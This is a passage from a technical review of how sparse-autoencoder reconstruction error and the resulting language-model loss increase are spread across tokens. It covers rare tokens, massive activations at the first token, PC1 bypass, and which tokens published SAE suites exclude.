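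The post lists the 20 tokens with the largest average excess at layer 6, among those that occur at least five times. These tokens have no obvious pattern, and the excess varies a lot between occurrences of the same token. wesg concludes that the failures depend more on context than on the token itself.

Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reconstruction error. They ran published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, dropping the first 200 positions because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, and tried to predict the squared error at each token. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that error. In a comparison on Gemma 2 9B, the token's identity predicted the error much less well than the activation did, except in the first few layers, where it did better. The activation's norm, the number of active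 directions and the model's own loss were also much weaker predictors. The tokens that an SAE reconstructs badly are therefore not simply the ones where the model's own loss is high.

Their explanation for the success of a linear function is that much of the error consists of features missing from the dictionary. Suppose the missing features have perpendicular unit directions $y_i$, and each is either absent or present with strength $s_i$. If the SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly, projecting the activation onto the vector $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ gives the squared error exactly:

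$$a^\top h = \sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2 = \|h - \hat h\|^2$$

Under this model, a token is hard to reconstruct when its activation contains many features the autoencoder lacks, or a few strong ones. Real features vary in strength and aren't quite perpendicular, so the prediction is only approximate.

A larger dictionary has fewer missing features, but it doesn't seem to spread the error more evenly over tokens. For pairs of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted the larger SAE's squared error at each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's error by a single constant. The fit was good, though it weakened as the sizes grew further apart. Larger SAEs thus mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. If every error shrinks by the same factor, the average falls, but the worst 1% of tokens keep the same share of the total error.

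A large reconstruction error in the activation at a token doesn't have to raise the loss there. Engels and colleagues split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. Both parts raised the average loss roughly in proportion to their size, but they did not test whether this holds for individual tokens.

### Three ways for a token to be rare

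An SAE's reconstruction may raise the loss because the token whose activation it replaces is rare, because the next token is rare, or because common tokens form a rare phrase. Suppose "axolotl" is a single token and the text reads "the axolotl is". At "the", the current token is common and the next is rare, while at "axolotl" the reverse is true. The phrase "a purple senator" contains no rare tokens, but the combination may never have appeared in the SAE's training data.

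The 20 worst tokens seem fairly rare, but wesg found no correlation between a token's frequency and its excess KL divergence. Sampling noise could explain both observations, since it pushes rare tokens to the top of such a ranking even if rarity doesn't increase the divergence. The KL divergence at a position depends only on the tokens read so far, so the analysis presumably groups predictions by the token just read. If so, wesg tested whether the rarity of the token whose activations the SAE replaces matters, but not whether the rarity of the next token does.

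In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave GPT-2 inputs of BOS and one other token, and measured how well published SAEs reconstructed the activation at that token. At all three layers they show, the squared error was lower the more often the token appears in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The SAEs also used fewer directions for common tokens. Among the 92,000 most common pairs of tokens, more frequent pairs also had lower error, but the trend was less clear. They suggest that common pairs consist mostly of common tokens, which the SAE already reconstructs well.

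They attribute the effect to an imbalance in the training data. Some short sequences of tokens occur more than a million times as often as others, so training an SAE to minimise average squared error favours precise reconstruction of the frequent ones. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the directions in these SAEs reconstruct common single tokens.

Both analyses used SAEs that the researcher Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small, so differences between models can't explain why one found an effect and the other didn't. The measurements, however, have little in common:

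| | wesg | Dooms and Wilhelm |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Passages of 128 tokens | BOS and one or two tokens |
| Quantity | KL divergence beyond that of random errors of the same size | Squared reconstruction error |
| Relation to frequency | No correlation | Lower error for frequent tokens and pairs |

An SAE can memorise the activations of common tokens directly after BOS, but not at position 100, where the preceding text makes each occurrence different. Common tokens should keep some of this advantage later in the text, because Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last token's activation in a longer prompt remains very similar to its activation on its own. But they caution in the forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* that activations from such short inputs approximate the originals only in squared error and don't preserve the model's loss.

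As with position, subtracting the damage from random errors removes part of any frequency effect, because larger SAE errors on rare tokens are compared with larger random errors. Part of the effect should remain, though, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error when errors are small. Doubling the error might raise the divergence from 0.03 to 0.12 nats for the SAE and from 0.01 to 0.04 for the random vector, so the excess would rise from 0.02 to 0.08. The lack of correlation between the excess and token frequency is therefore some evidence against a strong frequency effect in running text.

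It is weak evidence, because noisy averages dilute correlations. Assume that the true mean excess varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, and that single occurrences of a token vary by 0.5. For tokens that occur five times, the measured averages have a variance of $0.1^2 + 0.5^2/5 = 0.06$, of which only 0.01 is real. A true correlation of −0.3 with frequency would then appear as

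$$-0.3 \times \sqrt{0.01/0.06} \approx -0.12$$

The result could also depend on whether the correlation uses token frequency or its logarithm, which the post doesn't specify. Token frequencies differ by factors of many thousands, so a few very common tokens can dominate a correlation that uses raw frequency.

Dooms and Wilhelm come closer to the loss with their remedy, a lookup table that adds a learned vector for the current token to the SAE's reconstruction. The entry for each token starts from the activation that the token has directly after BOS, so even a token that never occurs in SAE training gets a reasonable entry. They compared briefly trained SAEs with and without the table at three layers of Pythia-1.4B:

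| Layer | Loss increase, standard SAE | Loss increase with lookup table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The increases are percentages of the original model's loss. The table helps, so errors in representing the current token, or the directions that an SAE uses to avoid them, affect predictions. But the increases are averages over all tokens, and common tokens make up most of any text, so most of the improvement may have come from them. Measuring the improvement separately for rare and common tokens would be a simple way to find out.

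### When the next token is rare

The rarity of the correct next token affects the loss by another route. Suppose splicing makes the model lose some of the context and fall back on how common each token is in general. If $u$ is a token's general frequency and $p$ its original probability, the spliced model might assign it

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,u$$

The per-token loss increase is then

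$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{q} = -\ln\!\left(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\,\frac{u}{p}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this gives the following increases:

| Correct next token | $p$ | $u$ | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare name that the context makes likely | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.22 |
| "the" where the context makes it likely | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A rare name that the context gives no hint of | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
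| "the" where the context makes it unlikely | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.59 |

In this invented model, the loss rises more on average for rare next tokens than for common ones, although the SAE reconstructs no token's activation especially badly. The loss rises when the context had made the next token more likely than usual, whether that token is rare or common. Rare tokens are affected more because a model can predict them well only with such context. Names copied from earlier in a text, technical terms and recalled facts would be among the most affected predictions. KL divergence at a position wouldn't show this pattern, because it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

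Published evidence about rare next tokens is indirect. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned an SAE with 16,384 directions for Google's Gemma-2b. For each direction, they listed the ten vocabulary entries whose scores it raises most. They then grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency and checked how many in each group appear on at least one list. Fine-tuning on general web text, rather than web text similar to physics papers, produced lists that covered far fewer of the rare tokens and a higher average loss with the SAE spliced in.

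The 16,384 lists of ten entries can hold at most 163,840 different tokens, so they can't cover Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000. But a token doesn't need its own direction, because several directions together can raise its score. Muhamed and colleagues report only the average loss increase over the test text. Breaking it down by the frequency of the next token would make the results more conclusive.

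They also trained SAEs with an objective designed for the tail. Instead of averaging the training losses $L_i$ in a batch of $N$ examples, it combines them as

$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this training objective is the ordinary average of the losses in the batch, and when $t$ is large it approaches the largest of them. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, while $t = 10$ gives 2.93. SAEs trained this way detected rare concepts better than ordinary SAEs did, but the language model's average perplexity was comparable with either kind spliced in, so average perplexity would not have revealed the improvement.

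*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a more extreme gap in artificial data, where the true features are known and some are far more active than others. Four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%, in each case the most active ones. The experiment shows that an SAE can easily miss less active features and still explain most of the variance, but it can't show how much a missing feature raises the loss, because the artificial data have no next-token predictions.

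Rare tokens can have the largest average loss increase without accounting for most of the overall increase. Suppose the rarest tokens make up 2% of predictions and their loss rises by an average of 0.5 nats, while the loss on other tokens rises by an average of 0.09. The increase is then more than five times as large for the rarest tokens, but they contribute only 0.010 of the 0.098 nats averaged over all predictions, or about a tenth.

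### Formulaic and multilingual text

Some types of text, like some tokens, are much rarer than others in the SAE's training data. When Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs on parts of the Pile, splicing raised the loss least on mathematics exercises, possibly because they are so formulaic, and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings.

If Europarl is hard because the SAEs' training text was mostly English, as they conjecture, then rarity in the training data does raise the loss. Ordinary French and German words are common in their own languages but rare in mostly English text. However, the comparison isn't controlled. The language model was trained on the same kind of mostly English text, and parliamentary speeches differ from the other parts of the Pile in style as well as language. Training a second SAE on multilingual text and testing both on Europarl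 would separate the effect of the SAE's training data from these other factors.

The good result on mathematics may hide damage at the tokens that matter most. Suppose an exercise has 30 tokens of formulaic wording and a three-digit answer. If splicing does not change the loss on the wording but raises the loss on each digit by 0.5 nats, the average increase over the 33 tokens is only 0.045 nats. To find out whether the spliced model can still calculate, an evaluator would have to score the answers separately.

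Mathematical notation also seems stable under other kinds of disturbance. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, changes the model's predictions slightly, much as splicing does. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) ranks tokens by the average KL divergence that quantization causes. The 50 most stable tokens include most digits, many brackets and the commands for fractions and square roots. The low loss increase on mathematics may therefore be due as much to the predictability of the text as to the quality of the SAE.

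*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quantizing Qwen3-8B changed the most likely next token at 124 of 6,531 positions, and no single token was involved more than three times. This fits the GPT-2 result that the tokens with the worst SAE damage have no obvious pattern, although 124 changes are too few to detect a weak effect of token frequency.

SAEs can represent common tokens inconsistently, a problem that reconstruction error doesn't measure. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two families of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by finding directions in each that respond to the same token. For code and mathematics tokens, the two families agreed in 93% of cases, to within two layers, on the number of layers where the direction was causally necessary. For function words, such as "of" and "the", they agreed in only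 29%. The paper suggests that several directions can together represent a very frequent word, and that each SAE divides the word's importance among them differently. The loss increase might therefore stay small for such words while explanations of them remain unreliable.

### Breakdowns from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent example of uneven damage concerns tokens with large norms. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B and two others that choose their active directions mainly by the angle to the activation, with much less weight on its length. All three had nearly the same average scores. They then sorted tokens by the norm of the activation, measured from the SAE's bias vector, and looked at the top quarter:

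| | Standard SAE | One length setting for all directions | One per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, overall | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Explained variance, top quarter by norm | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

An explained variance of −184 means that the squared error is 185 times the variance. In the top quarter, the standard SAE's reconstructions are 9.5 times as long as the activations they replace. Including that quarter would pull a plain average over all tokens far below zero, so the overall score must use a different selection of tokens or a different formula. The figure for the quarter is also an average, and a few tokens with massive activations could account for most of it.

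The error may also do less harm than its size suggests, because normalization makes later layers much less sensitive to a reconstruction's length than to its direction. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random tokens, the KL divergence was 219 times as large as when they swapped only the norms. The loss and KL scores of the three SAEs differ by 0.002 or less, but these too are averages over all tokens. Measuring the loss increase for the top quarter alone would show whether the standard SAE's error there affects predictions.

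*Breaking the Block* (2025) reports KL divergence in separate tables for special tokens and for all tokens. Breakdowns by word frequency are much harder to find, as are high percentiles of the loss increase in newer models and the share of the total increase that comes from the worst tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines reconstruction error in unusual detail, but it reports the loss increase from splicing in reconstructions only as a single average for each model.

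An evaluator with saved per-token results could measure the effect of frequency directly. For each prediction, they would record the loss increase and how often the current token, the next token and the pair occur in the SAE's training text. Regressing the loss increase on position and the logarithms of the three counts would estimate how it varies with each while holding the others fixed. Adding the original model's probability for the correct token to the regression would show whether the loss on rare next tokens rises mainly when the context had made them likely.

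Researchers also know little about which abilities suffer. In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders (2024) argued for running spliced models on established benchmarks to find the kinds of tasks that SAE reconstructions degrade. Such tests would reveal failures of copying or factual recall that involve too few tokens to noticeably change the average loss.

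*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) found that a prompt's reconstruction error did little to predict how well the effects of single SAE directions explain the model's behaviour when several directions act together. It tested six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B on copying, subject–verb agreement and working out which of two people receives an object. Across the three tasks, the rank correlations between the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the errors in these explanations lay between −0.11 and 0.03. The experiment combined individual directions instead of replacing activations with whole reconstructions, so the loss increase on the same prompts could still follow the FVU more closely.

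## Experiments that change only some tokens

An ordinary splice replaces the activations at every token at once, so it can't show which token's reconstruction raised the loss at a given target position. To find out, an experimenter has to change the reconstructions at some tokens and leave the rest alone.

Write $\Delta_t(S)$ for the loss increase at target position $t$ when the experimenter splices only at the positions in $S$. The first token's effect on position 50 then has two reasonable definitions:

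$$\Delta_{50}(\{1\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{50}(\text{all}) - \Delta_{50}(\text{all but } 1)$$

Suppose replacing only the first token's activation raises the loss at position 50 by 0.3 nats, replacing all the others raises it by 0.1, and replacing all of them raises it by 0.5. Replacing the first activation then adds 0.3 nats on its own but 0.4 nats when the others are also replaced, because the errors reinforce each other. An evaluator deciding whether to keep the first token's original activation needs the 0.4 figure.

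One spliced run gives the loss at every target position, but for only one choice of $S$, so measuring each source separately in a 128-token text takes 128 spliced runs. Published experiments instead change one position or a small group of tokens.

### Replacing one ordinary token

In March 2024, a researcher replaced only the activation at token 32 in GPT-2 small to help explain why SAE errors did more damage than random error vectors of the same length. One possible explanation was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens point in similar directions and build up, while independent random errors partly cancel. Errors from different tokens cannot build up when only one activation is replaced.

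The divergence was smaller than in a full splice, but the SAE reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as a random error at both token 32 and token 33. The one exception was token 33 with the replacement at layer 11, where almost no attention remains to carry an error forward. Build-up across tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation. The test also shows directly that an error at an ordinary token changes later predictions. But it averages over contexts and replaces activations at only one position, so it can't show whether an error at token 32 matters more or less than one at token 1.

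In the comparison with 500 random vectors, the same researcher also replaced a single activation, this time at position 48 and layer 6. All other activations were intact, so errors from other replaced activations can't explain why some SAE reconstructions did about average damage and others far more.

The random vectors in both tests were equally likely to point in any direction, unlike real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the full-splice comparison with two more realistic kinds of error: the difference between two real activations from other tokens, and the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Both did much more damage than the original random errors, and the amount was generally closer to the damage from the SAE's error, although how close varied considerably between layers.

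At layer 6, the SAE errors and the realistic errors did nearly the same damage on average. If that also holds for single tokens, the reconstructions that looked far worse than random at position 48 may be closer to typical, and the ones that looked average may be unusually harmless, though the spread between them would remain. Lee and Heimersheim replaced all positions and mainly reported means, so nobody seems to have repeated the single-token tests with the better baselines.

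Their other experiment suggests one source of the spread. They scaled SAE errors to different lengths and found that the KL divergence stayed low for short errors, then rose roughly linearly with length. If individual tokens follow this average curve, fairly similar errors at two tokens could raise the KL divergence by very different amounts when only one error is long enough to be past the flat part of the curve.

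### Training an autoencoder without the extreme tokens

The clearest evidence about tokens with massive activations comes from a training experiment. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan removed every training activation whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median. They trained SAEs on the rest, then spliced the SAEs into the model at all tokens, including those with the kind of activation they had removed. They also trained SAEs with several other kinds of preprocessing, which they reversed before splicing.

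The table shows the loss with each SAE spliced in, averaged over three training seeds:

| Preprocessing | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard SAE) | 4.11 | 3.20 | 2.50 | 3.04 |
| Extreme tokens removed | 5.32 | 3.50 | 2.87 | 3.77 |
| Each activation scaled to length 1 | 4.13 | 3.19 | not listed | not listed |
| Mean coordinate subtracted, then scaled to length 1 | 4.13 | 3.20 | 2.66 | 3.04 |
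| Whitening (variance roughly equalised across directions) | 4.14 | 3.20 | 2.46 | 3.04 |

Removing the extreme tokens from the training data raised the loss by 0.31 to 1.21 nats compared with the standard SAE. In GPT-2, the increase cut the typical probability of the correct token to 30% of its value with the standard SAE. The other methods kept the extreme tokens, and their largest increase was 0.15 nats, in Qwen.

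This comparison only points to the extreme tokens if the two SAEs reconstruct ordinary tokens equally well. Delisle and Tan checked this by computing the FVU on tokens below the cutoff:

| Content FVU on ordinary tokens | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 13.6% | 22.9% | 27.8% | 19.8% |
| Extreme tokens removed | 13.4% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 19.5% |

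In three of the models, the SAE trained without extreme tokens did very slightly better on ordinary tokens, so its much higher loss must come almost entirely from its reconstructions of the extreme tokens. These make up about 1.4% of all tokens in GPT-2.

The result for Qwen is less clear because the error on ordinary tokens also rose, by 23%. A standard SAE raises Qwen's loss by about 0.115 nats. If the loss increase were proportional to the error, 23% more error would add about 0.03 nats, but the observed difference is 0.36 nats. The extreme tokens probably account for most of the difference in Qwen too, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

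### Where the extra loss in GPT-2 must fall

Delisle and Tan report averages, not the loss at each target position, but the position of the extreme tokens in GPT-2 can be inferred. The 64 test passages contain 4,545 tokens below the cutoff, or 71 per passage, so a share of 1.4% corresponds to one extreme token per passage. This must be the first token, because massive activations in GPT-2 occur only there.

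Each passage has about 71 predictions, and the average loss rose by 1.21 nats. If the whole increase came from the first prediction, its loss would have to rise by about 86 nats, whereas a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of only 10.8 nats. Nearly all the extra loss must therefore come from later predictions, even though the SAE reconstructed the activations at those positions as well as before. This supports Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that the large-norm directions at the first position matter for the loss on other tokens.

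The same calculation is less decisive for other models. In Pythia-1.4B, extreme tokens are 2.9% of all tokens, so an increase of about 11 nats at each of them would explain the average increase. That is about as bad as guessing uniformly at every one of these tokens, which seems unlikely but not impossible. In Qwen, the increase would need to be about 19 nats.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest why so few tokens can matter so much. Massive activations make a token's representation nearly constant across texts and layers, so it works like a hidden parameter of the model. Reconstructing such a token badly is like changing the model's weights, which would affect every later prediction.

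### Whether the autoencoder loses the massive part

The increases differ a lot between models, and the FVU figures suggest why. On all tokens, the SAE trained without extreme tokens has a total FVU of 3.53 in GPT-2 and a content FVU of 76.9. About 3.2% of the variance lies outside PC1, so errors there contribute $76.9 \times 0.032 \approx 2.45$ to the total. The remaining 1.08 is error along PC1, and dividing it by PC1's share of the variance gives an FVU of 1.12 along that direction. The same calculation for all four models gives:

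| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU along PC1 | 112% | 133% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Extra loss over a standard SAE (nats) | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

In GPT-2 and Gemma, the SAE does worse along PC1 than a constant guess, so it fails to reconstruct the massive part of the activation. In Qwen and Pythia, it reconstructs that part almost exactly, even though it was trained without extreme tokens, and its errors lie in other directions. The loss rises more in GPT-2 and Gemma. This agrees with the earlier account of normalization, in which an attention sink survives moderate errors but not the removal of its massive part. However, four models are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

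Total FVU doesn't predict the harm nearly as well. It is 6.44 in Gemma and 3.53 in GPT-2, but the loss rises more in GPT-2. In Qwen, the whitened SAE has 2.4 times the total FVU of the standard SAE but a lower loss.

### Leaving extreme tokens out of the splice

SAEs trained without extreme tokens show how much a very bad reconstruction can raise the loss, but not how much of an ordinary SAE's loss increase comes from the first token. The direct test is to use reconstructions at every token except the first, which keeps its original activation.

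Few published experiments do this, but Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, come close. They trained SAEs on a base model and on its chat version, and spliced each into both. SAEs from the other version failed on a small number of tokens with very large norms, which caused what the post calls "cascading errors". In most of their evaluations they therefore excluded these tokens. For two chat models they measured the loss increase both ways:

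| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss increase, extreme tokens excluded | Loss increase, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chat version | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Base version | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Chat version | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Base version | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The post does not specify whether "excluded" tokens were left out of the splice or only out of the average, but they almost certainly kept their original activations, or something close to them. Extreme tokens make up 0.17% of the total in the Qwen chat model. If the exclusion only affected the average, the loss at these tokens would have to be about 270 nats higher than elsewhere to raise the average by 0.46.

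On that reading, about two thirds of the loss increase from the base SAE in Qwen comes from reconstructing fewer than one token in 500. Of those tokens, 29% are BOS and the rest are within the first ten positions. In the Mistral chat model, 53% of such tokens are BOS and 46% are line breaks. An evaluator who excluded only the first token from reconstruction would miss many of them.

When the SAE is trained on the chat model itself, by contrast, the loss increase in both models is the same to two decimal places with or without the extreme tokens. In Qwen, including them lowers the share of loss recovered from 95.75% to 95.73%, a difference of about 0.002 nats. These SAEs learned to reconstruct the extreme tokens well enough that those tokens account for almost none of the loss increase.

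The harm from the first token therefore depends heavily on the SAE's training data. In Qwen, the base SAE beats the chat SAE only when the extreme tokens are excluded. A small amount of further training also reduces the problem. When Kissane and colleagues trained the base SAE further on 2.5 million activations from the Qwen chat model, its loss increase on all tokens fell from 0.70 to 0.39 nats. In Mistral, training on 5 million activations reduced it from 0.14 to 0.11 nats.

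### Splicing only the prompt or only the response

Kissane and colleagues also had the chat model answer about 50 instructions, then spliced the SAE into either the prompt or the response, again excluding extreme tokens. In Mistral, the chat SAE raised the loss on responses from 0.16 to 0.46 nats and lowered it on prompts from 3.25 to 3.17.

The loss increase on responses is almost four times the 0.08 nats that the same SAE adds on ordinary text. The model had chosen the most likely token at each step, so its original loss on the responses was close to zero and nearly any change would raise it. Responses are therefore a sensitive test of whether the SAE preserves the model's behaviour, but the increase is hard to compare with the one on web text.

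Each of these runs measured loss on the same part of the chat that it spliced. Splicing only the prompt and measuring loss on the response would show more about how errors spread between tokens, because any increase in loss would have to reach the response through attention. It would also match a common use of SAEs, in which researchers analyse a prompt to explain the answer.

### Keeping PC1 out of the autoencoder

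Delisle and Tan's remedy, PC1 bypass, preserves one coordinate of the original activation at every token instead of the whole activation at a few tokens. It has five steps:

1. Compute the mean activation $\mu$ and the PC1 direction $v_1$, a vector of length 1, from the training data.
2. For each activation $x$, compute its PC1 coordinate, $c = v_1^\top (x - \mu)$.
3. Remove that part, which leaves $r = x - \mu - c\,v_1$.
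4. Train an SAE to reconstruct $r$.
5. When splicing, add the mean and the original PC1 part back to the SAE's output $\hat r$.

The activation that the later layers receive is

$$\hat x = \mu + \hat r + c\,v_1$$

A standard SAE already reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so restoring it exactly can't be the main benefit. The benefit is that the SAE no longer has to use its limited number of active directions on PC1. They compared the splice costs of one standard SAE and one bypass SAE in each of nine models, on 256 passages:

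| Model | Standard SAE | PC1 bypass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |

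The large gain in Qwen is reliable, but some of the small ones may not be. In the preprocessing experiment, which used three seeds but only 64 passages, bypass lowered the loss by 0.043 nats in Qwen and 0.011 in Pythia-1.4B, much as in the table, but by less than 0.0001 in GPT-2. The 8.3% reduction for GPT-2 is only 0.007 nats, so a different seed or set of passages could easily remove it.

Bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 coordinate, which might give it an unfair advantage. Delisle and Tan therefore also trained bypass SAEs with 63 active directions instead of 64. In Qwen, these SAEs kept about 92% of the reduction in loss.

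### Which tokens gain from the bypass

To find out which tokens the bypass helps, they split the squared error outside PC1 by token norm in three models:

| Model | Tokens | Share of tokens | Error, standard SAE | Error, bypass | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Large norm | 1.4% | 247 | 106 | 16% |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 98.6% | 576 | 565 | 84% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Large norm | 2.9% | 159 | 61 | 47% |
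| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 97.1% | 385 | 382 | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large norm | 1.9% | 21,004 | 2,506 | 67% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary | 98.1% | 1,167 | 989 | 33% |

At large-norm tokens, the error falls by 57% in GPT-2, 61% in Pythia and 88% in Qwen. At ordinary tokens, it falls by only 1% or 2% in GPT-2 and Pythia, but by 15% in Qwen. A standard SAE in Qwen has more capacity to regain because, even at ordinary tokens, an average of 27 of its 64 active directions are partly aligned with PC1, compared with fewer than three in the other two models.

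These shares describe the reconstruction error, not the loss. If the loss increase from ordinary tokens in Qwen were proportional to their error, a 15% improvement could explain at most 15 percentage points of the 44% reduction in the loss increase from splicing. The rest would have to come from better reconstructions of the large-norm tokens. An experimenter could check this by splicing in the bypass reconstruction at large-norm tokens and the standard one everywhere else, then doing the reverse.

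The benefit of bypass also depends on the layer. In a separate test on Pythia-1.4B, bypass lowered the loss by 0.011 nats at layer 3, where PC1 accounted for 94% of the variance, by 0.006 nats at layer 12 (93%) and by 0.002 nats at layer 23, the last layer (11%).

### Short passages, small dictionaries and middle layers

Delisle and Tan trained and tested their main SAEs on passages of at most 128 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In longer texts, an increase in the first token's own prediction loss would have less effect on the average loss. The increase it causes in later tokens' losses would not be diluted in this way, provided that those tokens still attend to the first one. The experiments don't show whether the 1.21 nats in GPT-2 would hold at position 1,000.

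The dictionaries are also small, with four directions per activation dimension. They have 3,072 directions in GPT-2 and 9,216 in Gemma-2-2B, while the SAEs behind Lieberum and colleagues' position curves have 131,000. A larger dictionary might reconstruct ordinary tokens better, so that extreme tokens account for a larger share of the remaining damage. It could also have enough spare directions to represent the extreme tokens well.

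Most of the experiments use a layer in the middle of the model, and massive activations may matter more in earlier layers. Delisle and Tan tested this without an SAE by removing the PC1 part from the output of one early feed-forward network. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91 nats. Restoring the original PC1 coordinate at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.82, so most of the damage had already happened between the two layers. Replacing PC1 with its mean at the middle layer raised the loss only to 4.61. An SAE that failed to reconstruct the massive activations in an early layer of Llama could therefore raise the loss much more than one that did so in the middle. In GPT-2, the loss was 3.93 before the early removal and 3.91 after it.

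None of these experiments plots loss by target position, but one check on GPT-2 gives indirect evidence. Delisle and Tan deleted the SAE's directions from the reconstruction one at a time and ranked them by the resulting rise in average loss. Only 5.5% of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained from another seed. When they left the prediction at the first position out of the average, the figure rose to 70%. The ranking must have changed substantially, which suggests that deleting many of the original top 50 mainly harmed the prediction at the first position.

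The size of the effect is consistent with this. Deleting one of the top 50 directions in GPT-2 raised the average loss by 0.097 nats, which would be roughly 7 nats if the whole increase fell on one of about 70 predictions. Removing one direction from the first token's reconstruction thus seems to harm mostly that token's own prediction, while losing the whole massive part harms the predictions after it.

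## Which tokens published evaluations leave out

An SAE trained without massive activations can raise the loss by more than a nat when its reconstructions replace the activations at tokens that have them. Developers of several widely used SAE suites trained them in roughly this way, leaving out the BOS token or every activation with a very large norm. Whether their published loss figures include this increase depends on which tokens they also left out when replacing activations and when averaging the loss.

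| SAEs or benchmark | Year | Left out of training | Left out of the splice | Left out of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 2024 | Not stated; each activation scaled to length 1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemma Scope, base models | 2024 | BOS, end-of-sequence, padding | Not stated | BOS, end-of-sequence, padding |
| Gemma Scope, chat model | 2024 | Tokens that open the user's turn | Not stated | Not stated |
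| Llama Scope | 2024 | BOS, end-of-sequence | Not stated | Not stated |
| SAEBench | 2025 | Differs between the SAEs tested | Unclear | BOS, end-of-sequence, padding |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2025 | As in Gemma Scope, by reference | Not stated | BOS, end-of-sequence, padding |
| Qwen-Scope | 2026 | Extremely large norms, cutoff not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs | 2026 | Padding | Nothing | Padding |

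None of the developers of the released suites specify which tokens' activations they replaced with reconstructions. Lieberum and colleagues mask special tokens "when aggregating the results", and McDougall and colleagues use the same words, which leave unclear whether the BOS token kept its original activation.

To train SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues took ordinary documents and added the tokens that open a user's turn at the start and the tokens that open the model's turn at the end. They trained on every position except the opening ones, because those tokens are the same in every document and their activations have much larger norms. The closing tokens are also always the same, but their activations depend on the text before them, so the SAE can still learn something from them.

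McDougall and colleagues instead made their chat SAEs by further training the base-model SAEs on real user prompts and the models' responses. They describe their training only where it differs from the first release, and they don't mention the opening tokens. Because the training text is so different, it's unclear whether the earlier exclusion of those tokens still applies.

They also fine-tuned a few SAEs with the reconstructions spliced into the model. The loss for this stage combines the squared error with the KL divergence from the original predictions:

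$$\mathcal L = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

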